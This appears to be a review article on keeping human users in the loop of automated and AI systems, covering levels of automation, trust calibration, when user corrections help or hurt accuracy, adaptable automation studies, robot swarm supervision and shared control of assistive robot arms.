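# Keeping a human user in the decision loop of an autonomous system: effects on performance and on user trust

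## What it means to keep a user in the loop, and how trust and performance are measured

"Human in the loop" means that a person sets, corrects or approves what an automated system does while it is in use. The loop is the control engineer's cycle of measuring a process, deciding on an adjustment and making it. Engineers first used such terms for power plants and aircraft. People now apply them to driver assistance, diagnostic software and AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. Researchers study whether the person's involvement improves the results and how it affects their trust in the system.

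An assistant that books flights might act alone, so that the traveller types "Lisbon, second weekend in May" and receives a ticket by email. Or it might find a flight and ask for her approval before buying it. She could also be involved in other ways, which demand different things of her. She could set a level of automation in advance, letting the assistant search and compare flights but making the purchase herself. She could edit its plan before it starts, removing a route with a night in Frankfurt. She could correct an output, such as a misspelt name on the booking form. She could answer approval prompts, each asking permission for one action, such as paying €240. She could watch it work and interrupt when it starts booking a flight to the wrong airport. Or she could leave it alone and check the finished booking while she can still cancel for free.

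All of these are forms of user involvement, meaning any act by which the user shapes the system's behaviour, but they require different knowledge at different moments. To set a level, the traveller has to judge the assistant in general, before she has seen it handle this trip. An approval prompt shows her one payment, often without the search that led to it. When she checks the finished booking, she has the most to look at and the least time to undo a mistake. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the loop metaphor, objects that the usual definition, which requires only human input "at some level", is too vague to mean much in practice. That objection seems fair, since a finding about approval prompts may have very little bearing on plan editing.

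Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divide a control task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They define ten levels of automation, from manual control to full automation, by whether the person, the computer or both perform each function. An assistant that helps search for flights, lets the traveller choose and then buys the ticket would be at the fifth level, "decision support". At the ninth, "supervisory control", the person only helps with monitoring.

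### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of relying on a system. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as a person's attitude that a human or machine acting for them will further their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. For a traveller, trust is the attitude that the assistant will do the booking well, and reliance is whether she accepts, changes or ignores its output. The two often go together, but she may trust the assistant and still book by hand because she is in a hurry and it takes too long to set up. She may also distrust it and use it anyway because her employer offers nothing else.

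Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured it in several ways in the same 75 people. The participants had to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, in 40 trials with two images each. In every trial they chose an image, saw the recommendation of an automated aid (correct 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group), chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust on a sliding scale, scored from 0 to 100. At the end they also completed two trust questionnaires, of 12 and 8 items. The ratings after each trial showed changes in trust that a questionnaire at the end cannot. Trust fell more after the aid failed than it rose after the aid succeeded, and it fell further when the person's final answer was also wrong. A trust score therefore depends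 on when the researcher asks, and to some extent on whether the user's own answers happened to be right.

The simplest behavioural measures of reliance are how often the user's final decision agrees with the system's, and how often she switches to the system's answer after giving her own. Neither accounts for whether the system was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that do. In this literature, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A stricter pair of measures requires the user to answer once before she sees the advice. "Relative AI reliance" is how often she switches to the correct answer when she began wrong and the system was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often she keeps her answer when she began right and the system was wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected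 such a first answer. Twenty also tested lay people or crowd workers, so the findings may not carry over to professionals.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the typical test of calibration, which is to make the system more or less trustworthy and measure how much people rely on it. Research on AI assistants has a more demanding, case-by-case version, in which the user should trust the system when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong.

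A user's trust can be high without being well placed. Suppose the assistant picks the right flight on eight trips out of ten. Anna rates her trust at 95 out of 100, accepts all ten bookings and gets two wrong tickets. Ben rates his at 60 and rejects only the two bad bookings. Carla also rates hers at 60 and rejects two bookings, but she rejects good ones and accepts both bad ones. On a trust questionnaire, Anna scores highest and Ben and Carla score the same. Ben and Carla also both accept eight bookings in ten, which matches the assistant's accuracy, so counting acceptances makes Carla's trust look as well placed as Ben's. Telling them apart requires comparing each decision with the correct answer.

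### Why engineers wanted people kept involved

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on process plants and flight decks. A designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves the operator whatever the designer could not automate, which in practice means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Automation also weakens the abilities needed to take over. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and someone who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date picture of its state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get that picture. Takeovers usually happen because something has gone wrong, so they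 require more skill than normal operation.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The operator must also judge whether the computer is deciding well, even though the computer was installed because it decides better than the operator. She called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. Her remedies included having operators control the system by hand for a short period in every shift or, if managers thought that was absurd, practice on a simulator.

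Later researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Kaber and Endsley list its consequences as missed changes in the system, too much trust in the computer, lost awareness of the situation and decayed manual skill. In one of their cases, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the failure. When the compensation ended, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before it recovered. Kaber and Endsley also count an operator who merely accepts or rejects a computer's actions as out of the loop, because she takes no direct part in control. This definition is broader than everyday usage and would include a traveller who taps "approve" at every payment.

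Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, holds that Bainbridge's argument still holds after forty years and applies to AI. Her "automation conundrum" is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice trouble and take over. She cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The count leaves out accidents that the same automation prevented, so it cannot show that less automation would have been safer. The time available to step in also matters. A pilot may have seconds, while the traveller has until the cancellation deadline, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed.

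### When a user's corrections help

A user who can repair a system's mistakes can also damage its correct work. Let *p* be the system's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let the catch rate *c* be the share of its errors that the user finds and puts right, and the spoiling rate *s* the share of its correct outputs that the user makes wrong. The correct results then come from good outputs that survive the user and bad ones that the user repairs:

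joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The user improves on the system only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *ps*. The break-even point is a system accuracy, *p*, of *c*/(*c* + *s*), above which the user lowers performance on balance.

Suppose a user corrects half of a system's errors (*c* = 0.5) and spoils one correct output in twenty (*s* = 0.05); these rates are invented for illustration. If the system is 80% accurate, it makes 200 errors in 1,000 outputs. The user corrects 100 of them and spoils 40 of the 800 correct outputs, which raises accuracy to 86%. If the system is 98% accurate, it makes only 20 errors. At the same rates, the user corrects 10 and spoils 49 correct outputs, which lowers accuracy to 94.1%. This user improves accuracy only when the system's own accuracy is below about 91%. To improve the 98% system, the user would have to spoil fewer than about one correct output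 in a hundred.

Real rates vary a good deal. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their published counts are enough to calculate *c* and *s*. In one study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips with a real AI tool. In another, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a case in which the gains and losses almost exactly cancel out. Participants overrode 35.1% of the wrong recommendations and adopted 81.6% of the correct ones.

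| Case | System alone (*p*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Spoiling rate (*s*) | With the user | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, weaker system | 80% | 50% | 5% | 86% | 91% |
| Illustration, stronger system | 98% | 50% | 5% | 94.1% | 91% |
| Bowel lesions (Campagner and colleagues) | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 80% | 88% |
| Knee scans (Campagner and colleagues) | 80% | 66% | 20% | 77% | 77% |
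| *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* | 66.7% | 35.1% | 18.4% | 66.1% | 66% |

The radiologists were better than the endoscopists at catching errors, but they made the results worse because they spoiled 249 correct outputs and repaired only 203 wrong ones. The endoscopists repaired 1,199 wrong outputs and spoiled 424 correct ones.

In the knee study, such losses arose mainly because radiologists rarely accepted correct suggestions from the AI, rather than from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, including one's own correct judgement. When the radiologists began wrong and the AI was right, they changed to the correct answer in 16% of cases, compared with 77% for the endoscopists. When they began right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in only 9% of cases, compared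 with 36% for the endoscopists. The tasks and tools also differed, so the comparison does not show what either group would have done in the other's place, but it does show that a group with more automation bias can do better overall.

Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version of the condition, in which a combination does better than both of its members only if each corrects the other's errors often enough. In three of the seven studies, doctors with the AI did better than either alone, and in all three the doctors alone had been more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors alone, and the doctors' final decisions were less accurate than the AI's.

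The formula holds for any rates, but the illustration keeps *c* fixed as *p* rises, which probably overstates the share of errors the user catches. If Bainbridge is right about attention, people catch a smaller share when errors are rare. If *c* is 0.2 and *s* stays at 0.05, the break-even point drops from 91% to 80%.

A user's own knowledge does not directly determine how many of a system's errors they catch. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of people with a language model on judgements about AI safety. The committees were right on 62.5% of items and the model on 65.3%, but they failed on different items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have reached 78.0%. Yet AI assistance changed people's accuracy by only a few points, and sometimes lowered it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar obstacle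 on 122 low-confidence questions. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

### The choice of baseline

Many experiments compare users who have help with similar users working without it, rather than with the system working alone, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the combination looks better or worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and an improvement on both the person and the AI "synergy". They describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, which is 14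 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%, better than either alone. The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 on Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations. They did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search and code the literature. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of the two by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 effect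 sizes allowed the second comparison.

Individual results vary widely around both averages. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the averages apply far more to accepting and correcting outputs than to setting levels or editing plans. The loss may not be permanent. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that human–AI combinations do better when people get explanations and later learn whether they were right.

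The remaining baseline is a system that people refuse to use. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. In such places, how accurate the system would be without human intervention doesn't matter, because operators don't let it run that way.

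Suppose the 98% system in the earlier illustration drops to 94.1% when users may change its outputs, and that people working by hand manage 80%. If more than about 22% of users would reject a system whose outputs they cannot change and do the work themselves, letting users intervene raises average accuracy, even though it makes the system's own results worse. This holds only if the chance to intervene persuades those users to use the system, which experiments have to establish separately for each kind of system.

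## Operators who choose how much the automation does

One way to let users intervene is adaptable automation, in which the user raises or lowers the level of automation. In adaptive automation, the machine changes the level itself, for instance after an alarm, when the user starts making errors, or when sensor readings suggest that she is overloaded. Researchers have mostly studied adaptive automation. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), an experiment with an assembly robot, cites a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun in which papers on adaptive automation outnumber those on adaptable automation by ten to one.

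Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, used a simple version of such a switch. Participants saw lines flash on a screen and heard tones through earphones, and had to pick out the ones that were shorter than the rest. A program that was right 90% of the time did the same task. The researchers defined five levels of automation:

| Level | Who identifies the lines or tones |
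|---|---|
| Fully operator-controlled | The participant, without help |
| Mostly operator-controlled | The participant answers, sees the program's answer and may then change her own |
| Equal sharing | The participant leads for the left side of the screen or the left ear, and the program leads for the right |
| Mostly machine-controlled | The program answers, and the participant has three seconds to veto |
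| Fully machine-controlled | The program answers, and the participant can only watch and report a suspected fault |

Participants could move among the first four levels whenever they liked. The researchers used full machine control only for whichever task, lines or tones, the participant was not responsible for at the time.

### How people use the switch

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines five experiments in which 154 people ran a computer simulation of a complex workplace with up to six levels of automation. About 95% of them spent more than half their time at one preferred level. Participants strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale. Most switched levels rarely, and usually made only small adjustments when they did.

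People were willing to set a level of automation, but most of them rarely changed it afterward. Operators probably won't raise the automation in every busy spell and lower it in every quiet one, as a designer might expect. They may still care about the choice, since someone who has found a level that suits her has little reason to change it.

People also seem to value being able to change the level of automation, even if they rarely do. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024), in *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design*, ran the same online experiment with 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers. Some participants had automation that only analysed information, some had automation that also supported the decision, and some could switch between the two. Those who could switch rarely did, but having the option could increase their sense of autonomy, and it did not harm their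 performance or add to their workload.

The results were similar for the assembly robot. Eleven people built gearboxes with a robot arm whose speed they could set to 30%, 65% or 100% of its maximum. They changed the speed about once on average, and no one changed it more than five times. Most quickly raised it from the default of 65% to the maximum.

Participants in a study by Thropp and colleagues adapted somewhat more to the task, spending 30% of their time at the mostly machine-controlled level when they had one task and 41% when they had two. They spent very little time at equal sharing, the exact middle of the scale. The researchers suspect that dividing the work by left and right took too much effort to plan. If so, the general preference for intermediate levels may depend on how a particular level divides the work.

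### Performance in normal operation and after a failure

Thropp and colleagues concluded from a second experiment that the amount of control operators want does not necessarily reflect what they need. They randomly assigned 32 new participants from the same pool of students to the mostly operator-controlled or the mostly machine-controlled level, with no option to change. These participants generally did better than those who had chosen for themselves.

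Their numbers support a narrower conclusion, because most of the advantage of a fixed level seems to come from having more automation, and rather little from the absence of a choice. They measured performance by *d′*, which expresses how well a person tells targets from non-targets and is zero for someone who guesses. Averaged over lines and tones, the people who chose their level scored about 1.65. Among those with a fixed level, the score was 1.77 when the operator did most of the control and 2.27 when the machine did. The comparison between choosers and non-choosers is also uneven, because the choosers' average includes answers they gave before they saw the program's.

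A program that correctly identifies 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets would score about 2.56 on its own. Even the better group would probably have scored higher if it had never used the veto. The line task seems to be the reason. Across both fixed levels, people with the program's help averaged 2.84 on tones, better than the program alone, but only 1.37 on lines. They improved the program's results on the task they were good at and worsened them on the one they found hard, much as people did with bird pictures and fake hotel reviews in the experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe.

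The work above doesn't test what happens when the automation fails, but Endsley and Kaber did in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, defined by the same four functions, from monitoring to implementation, as in the researchers' 1997 paper. The researchers made the automation fail several times and measured how well people recovered.

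Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the system worked normally. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well, which is consistent with the out-of-the-loop problem. When the computer selected the option, people reported less workload and understood the situation better, though their performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

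That last result suggests that an intermediate level of automation is not necessarily a safe compromise. At one intermediate level, the computer chooses and the person acts, while at another they draw up a list of options together. Endsley and Kaber's experiment provides some support for the first arrangement and evidence against the second.

The results also mean the best level of automation depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting the computer carry out the actions saves an operator one minute per hour of normal running but adds 30 minutes to each recovery. It then saves time overall only if failures are more than 30 hours apart. An operator choosing a level would need to know the failure rate, and is unlikely to learn it from a session without failures.

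### When the machine changes the level

If operators rarely adjust the level of automation, the system could do it for them. One experiment compared the two approaches by having 36 people run a simulated process plant for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise, after three hours of training. One group set the level themselves. For a second group, the system changed the level after particular events, and for a third, it responded to their performance. No group clearly performed better than the others. People who set their own level managed the plant more actively and felt more self-confident, while those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, suggests that people can experience this kind of switching as a correction, which may also erode their trust.

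Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, found a drawback to controlling the automation. Participants simultaneously tracked a moving target, managed resources and watched for failures in an automated system. In the first of two experiments, a system estimated each person's engagement from electrical signals on the scalp and switched the tracking task between manual and automatic accordingly. In the second, participants pressed a button to get ten seconds of automatic tracking. Each participant in both experiments had a "yoked" partner, who received the same switches at the same times but had no influence over them, so any difference between partners had to come from controlling the automation.

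The brain-based system made no significant difference to performance. People who controlled the automation with the button managed resources worse than their partners and reported a higher workload. Those who pressed it most often also did worse at tracking, but this may be because people who were struggling asked for more help. The only significant difference between the button users and the users of the brain-based system was the button users' higher workload.

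These results are more consistent than they first appear. When a button gives ten seconds of help, the operator must decide whether to press it again each time the help runs out, while doing three other tasks. A level setting requires almost no further effort because it stays where the operator put it, and operators in the pooled experiments seldom changed it. Bailey and colleagues' result probably applies more to repeated requests for help than to settings.

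In the assembly-robot experiment, setting the speed involved some extra effort even though the setting lasted. Eleven people set the robot's speed themselves, six worked with a robot that slowed down as they came closer and sped up as they moved away, and ten worked with a robot that always ran at 65%. The people who set the speed reported more autonomy than the fixed-speed group but also higher task demands, though these were low in every group and fell with practice. A gearbox took 320 seconds on average with the self-adjusting robot, 381 seconds with the user-set robot and 446 seconds with the fixed one. The fixed robot's time is weak evidence about the effect of control, because that robot could never run faster than 65%. The difference between the self-adjusting and user-set robots is also uncertain, because only six people used the self-adjusting one.

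Johnson's meta-analysis covers 35 experiments published between 2000 and 2025 and compares changeable automation with fixed automation or manual control. Changeable automation improved task performance (Hedges' *g* of about 0.35), safety measures such as failure handling (0.30) and trust (0.40), and it reduced workload (0.50). It worked best when it responded to the user's state and least well when it responded to the user's performance. These figures are rough. Johnson does not list the 35 experiments, and the confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload have exactly the same width, which would be a surprising coincidence. Johnson also pools switching by users with switching by machines, so the averages do not show which of them should control the changes.

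### Asking the user before switching

A system can also propose a change and leave the decision to the user. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, the aviators responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a drifting circle on a target (tracking) and balanced fuel between tanks. The automation could take over any of these tasks. The researchers set its target score at 85% for tracking and 80% for the other three tasks, so that it would perform about as well as a novice or slightly better.

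A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. In "voluntary" sessions, a switch turned red when the estimate was too high, to suggest handing over a particular task, and green when it was too low, to suggest taking one back. The aviator could ignore either suggestion. In "forced" sessions, the system made the change itself and the aviator could not reverse it. Each aviator did two ten-minute sessions of each kind. In one of the two, an extra panel displayed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching.

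| Average result | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio score (out of 100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Fuel score (out of 100) | 77 | 83 | 78 | 79 |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Rated performance of the automation (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

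The aviators did much better on the radio task when they had the final say, and about as well or slightly better on the other tasks. Their workload ratings hardly changed. Being asked for a decision seems to have burdened them less than having to decide unprompted burdened Bailey and colleagues' participants, although the two groups differed greatly in experience.

Vogl and colleagues measured comprehension by freezing the simulation and asking the aviators questions. The aviators gave clearly better answers in the voluntary sessions, but one of the sample questions was which tasks the automation had recently taken over, which is easier to answer for someone who has just made the switch himself. They were no better in voluntary sessions at reporting the immediate state of the display, and on average slightly worse.

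The extra panel raised workload on the researchers' combined measure, contrary to their expectations. They conclude that aviators without the panel were also better at anticipating events, but the averages they report were better with the panel (0.72 and 0.54) than without it (0.21 and 0.36).

Voluntary handoffs scored significantly higher than forced ones on a combined measure of trust (*p* = 0.002). The questionnaire contributed little to this, since ratings of the automation's performance rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was larger in where the aviators looked. With the panel on, for example, the measured time spent looking at the fuel task while it was automated fell from 33% in forced sessions to 14% in voluntary ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as a sign of both more trust and better-calibrated reliance. More trust is plausible,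 but better calibration is harder to accept when the automation's target score is only 80%, because an aviator who stops watching may miss its mistakes. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs as the default, but acknowledge an argument for forced ones when a pilot is incapacitated or slow to respond, situations their sessions did not test.

### Trust among supervisors of robot swarms

A robot swarm is a group of robots that move together by following simple local rules, so its supervisor steers the whole group and cannot easily tell how well it is doing. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues had 20 people supervise 32 simulated robots searching for 100 hidden targets. In manual mode the participant chose the swarm's direction, and in autonomous mode a search algorithm did. In a mixed mode, participants could switch between the two at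 any time. If the swarm was finding few targets, the system recommended a switch and made it after a ten-second countdown, though the participant could reverse it.

Participants found an average of 74 targets in manual mode, 66 in mixed mode and 56 in autonomous mode. Their trust, rated during the search on a scale from −10 to +10, was also highest in manual mode (5.1), followed by mixed mode (4.0) and autonomous mode (2.6). Nam and colleagues think participants trusted the autonomous swarm less because they disliked having no control over it. But the autonomous swarm also found the fewest targets, which could explain the lower trust just as well.

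Two results support the researchers' explanation. In mixed mode, trust was about the same whether the participant or the algorithm was steering (4.1 and 3.7, a difference that could be due to chance), as we would expect if trust depended on being able to take over. Trust also had little to do with how many targets the swarm was finding at the time, with a correlation close to zero in manual and mixed modes and only 0.14 in autonomous mode.

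Participants in mixed mode made 6.5 switches on average, and the system made another 5.05 after a countdown ran out. Participants almost never switched without a recommendation. Their trust averaged 1.9 when they made the switch and 4.0 when the system made it. But people who switched more often did not trust the swarm less overall, so choosing to switch seems to reflect a temporary drop in trust more than a lasting opinion.

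Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tried to predict such dips. Fifty-one people supervised a ring of simulated robots looking for 30 survivors and used a slider to set how far the robots spread out. A wide ring moved faster, while a narrow one was better at confirming survivors. Participants reported whenever their trust rose or fell, and the simulation paused for a report if they had made none for 45 seconds. The researchers then modelled trust *T* from one moment to the next as

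*T*(next) = *aT* + *bP* + *g*

where *P* is the recent rate of finding survivors minus a benchmark based on the average rate since the start. The constants *a*, *b* and *g* take one set of values when *P* is negative and another when it is not, so trust can fall at a different speed from the one at which it rises. For everyone together, the model fitted best when "recent" meant the last 30 seconds.

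The participants fell into three groups. About 59% responded roughly symmetrically to good and bad spells, 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the reverse. Separate models for the groups predicted trust more accurately than a single model for everyone, so an interface that estimates its user's trust would first have to identify the user's group.

It is less clear how much this trust depended on the swarm's results. Williams and colleagues did not compare their model with one that leaves performance out. In the group that lost trust quickly, the fitted value of *b* is negative, so better results went with slightly lower trust within both good and bad spells. In Nam and colleagues' experiment, a participant's decision to switch modes was a clearer sign of low trust than the number of targets the swarm had just found.

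## Robot arm users who set how much help they get

The operators described so far chose which tasks the automation would do. With a robot arm, the person and the machine can both contribute to a single movement. In shared autonomy, software blends the user's command with its own, and the arm carries out the result. Much of this research is meant for people who have lost the use of their arms and steer a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair or a table.

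Steering such an arm by hand is slow because the user has to keep switching which movements the joystick controls. A joystick has two or three axes, but the gripper can move in three directions and turn in three more. Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms*, cite research in which this switching took about 18% of the time spent on a task. Three people who used an arm every day told the researchers that the switching had made them give up using it for basic tasks such as eating, and that they relied on caregivers instead.

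### How two commands become one movement

The system repeats the same steps many times a second. The user pushes the joystick, which gives a speed and direction for the gripper. The software estimates which object she is heading for, usually from the direction of her push and from how close the gripper is to each object, and calculates its own command for getting there. It then blends the two:

*a*(output) = *α* · *a*(robot) + (1 − *α*) · *a*(user)

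*α* is the robot's share of the command, from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the robot does. In many systems *α* rises with the software's confidence that it has identified the right object.

Suppose the user pushes the gripper forward at 10 cm per second, while the robot's command is 10 cm per second to the left. At *α* = 0.5 the blend is 5 cm per second forward and 5 cm per second left, so the gripper moves diagonally at about 7 cm per second, 45° from the user's direction. At *α* = 0.25 the angle would be 18°, and at 0.75 it would be 72°. If both commands pointed the same way, *α* would not affect the direction. If they were equal and opposite, they would cancel at *α* = 0.5 and the arm would stay still.

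### The dial study

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, let users set *α* themselves. They studied the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. Their 24 participants, most of them aged 30 or under, used a joystick to guide a robot arm to objects on a table. The software was given the identity of the goal object, so it could not steer toward the wrong one.

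Their system used the formula only for the direction of movement, and the joystick still set the speed. In the example above, the gripper would move diagonally at the full 10 cm per second and stop when the user let go. So even at *α* = 1, the user controlled when and how fast the arm moved, but not where it went.

In one part of the study, the researchers fixed *α* without telling participants its value. Each person grasped a small can in five pairs of attempts and said which attempt in each pair involved more help. Most could tell when the two *α* values were 0.2 apart, but not when they were 0.1 apart. The second attempts in the five pairs covered *α* values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. After each of these, participants used a five-point scale to rate four statements about their agency, such as whether they felt they were controlling the arm.

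Users' sense of agency fell on all four statements as the robot's share of control rose. Most of the drop was in the middle of the scale, with no reliable difference between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. Performance, measured by how short the gripper's path was, improved as the robot's share rose. Across the 120 attempts, a stronger sense of agency tended to go with a longer path (correlation 0.52).

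The design made the improvement in performance almost inevitable, because the robot's command always pointed straight at the object and giving it more weight straightened the path. The loss of agency is more informative, and it varied between attempts. In some attempts at high *α*, participants took close to the shortest path and still rated their agency above neutral.

Collier and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They measured the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the gripper took, which is 45° in the example above. Larger average angles were associated with a weaker sense of agency. This fits a theory in cognitive science that people feel in control when the outcome of an action matches what they expected. If the theory is right, someone who steers straight at the object might hardly notice a high *α*, because the robot would have little to correct.

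In the other part of the study, participants set *α* with a dial, which they could turn before or during an attempt. Each made eight attempts, four with a water bottle and four with a golf ball balanced on a tee. The researchers told them that speed did not matter.

| Across all 192 attempts | Share |
|---|---|
| Average *α* at or near 0.5 | 53.6% |
| Average *α* around 1 | 20.3% |
| *α* at 0 | 4.7% |
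| Dial not turned during the attempt | 66.7% |
| Dial turned far enough for a user to notice | 15.6% |

Collier and colleagues reported the spread of dial settings instead of a single average. The peak at 0.5 is hard to interpret because the dial started at 0.5 in every attempt, and participants may have left it there. Those who moved it away from the middle chose nearly full help about four times as often as none, even though it reduces agency. But nearly full help accounted for only 39 attempts (20.3%), which five people could have produced.

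People seldom changed the dial once they were moving, much like the operators who rarely switched levels. When they did, they almost always changed it just once. The researchers suspect that working a dial while steering took too much effort.

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, states that shared control consistently preserves users' sense of agency and satisfies them more than manual or fully automatic control. The dial study supports only part of this. Users who shared control with the robot felt more agency than those for whom the robot did all the steering, but less than those who steered by hand.

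### Trust can rise while agency falls

In *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) measured trust, which Collier and colleagues did not. Both studies used the same kind of blend. The 24 participants in the 2024 study moved a handle to make a robot arm in the next room follow a curving path for ten seconds, while tapping out a rhythm on a keyboard. The robot's share of control was either low (0 or 0.2) or high (0.6 or 0.8), and the researchers did not tell participants which.

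When the robot's share was high, participants followed the path more accurately, trusted the robot more and felt less workload. Two objective measures of workload, tapping accuracy and changes in pupil size, showed no clear difference. The researchers had expected the relationship between workload and trust to depend on the robot's share, but found no clear sign that it did.

People trusted the robot more when they had less control over it, the reverse of what Nam and colleagues found with robot swarms. But in both experiments, average trust was higher in the mode that got better results. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, more help meant better results because the robot had been built to follow the path very accurately. They acknowledge that their participants may simply have been more comfortable with a robot that performed well.

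Together with the dial study, this suggests that trust and agency can move in opposite directions. A user may be confident that the arm will reach the cup and still want to steer it there themselves. If so, a designer can't assume that someone who asks for less help distrusts the arm.

### When the robot is wrong

More help improved performance in both of these studies because the robot already had the goal or the path. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested shared autonomy with a robot that often failed. Its commands came from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. By itself, the robot succeeded only 8.3% of the time on unfamiliar arrangements of objects.

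Fourteen able-bodied people tried manual control and three ways of sharing, without knowing which was active. In all three, the robot had full control whenever the user let go of the joystick. They differed in what happened when the user pushed it. Under "takeover", *α* dropped to 0. Under "blending", it was always 0.5. Under the "cosine" rule it depended on the angle *θ* between the two commands:

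*α* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−6 cos *θ*))

This gives the robot nearly all the control when the commands agree (*α* = 0.998), half when they are perpendicular, and almost none when they are opposed (0.002).

| Mode | Success, simulated arm | Success, real arm | Workload, simulated (out of 100) | Workload, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Manual | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49 | 54 |
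| Blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53 | 39 |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31 | 41 |
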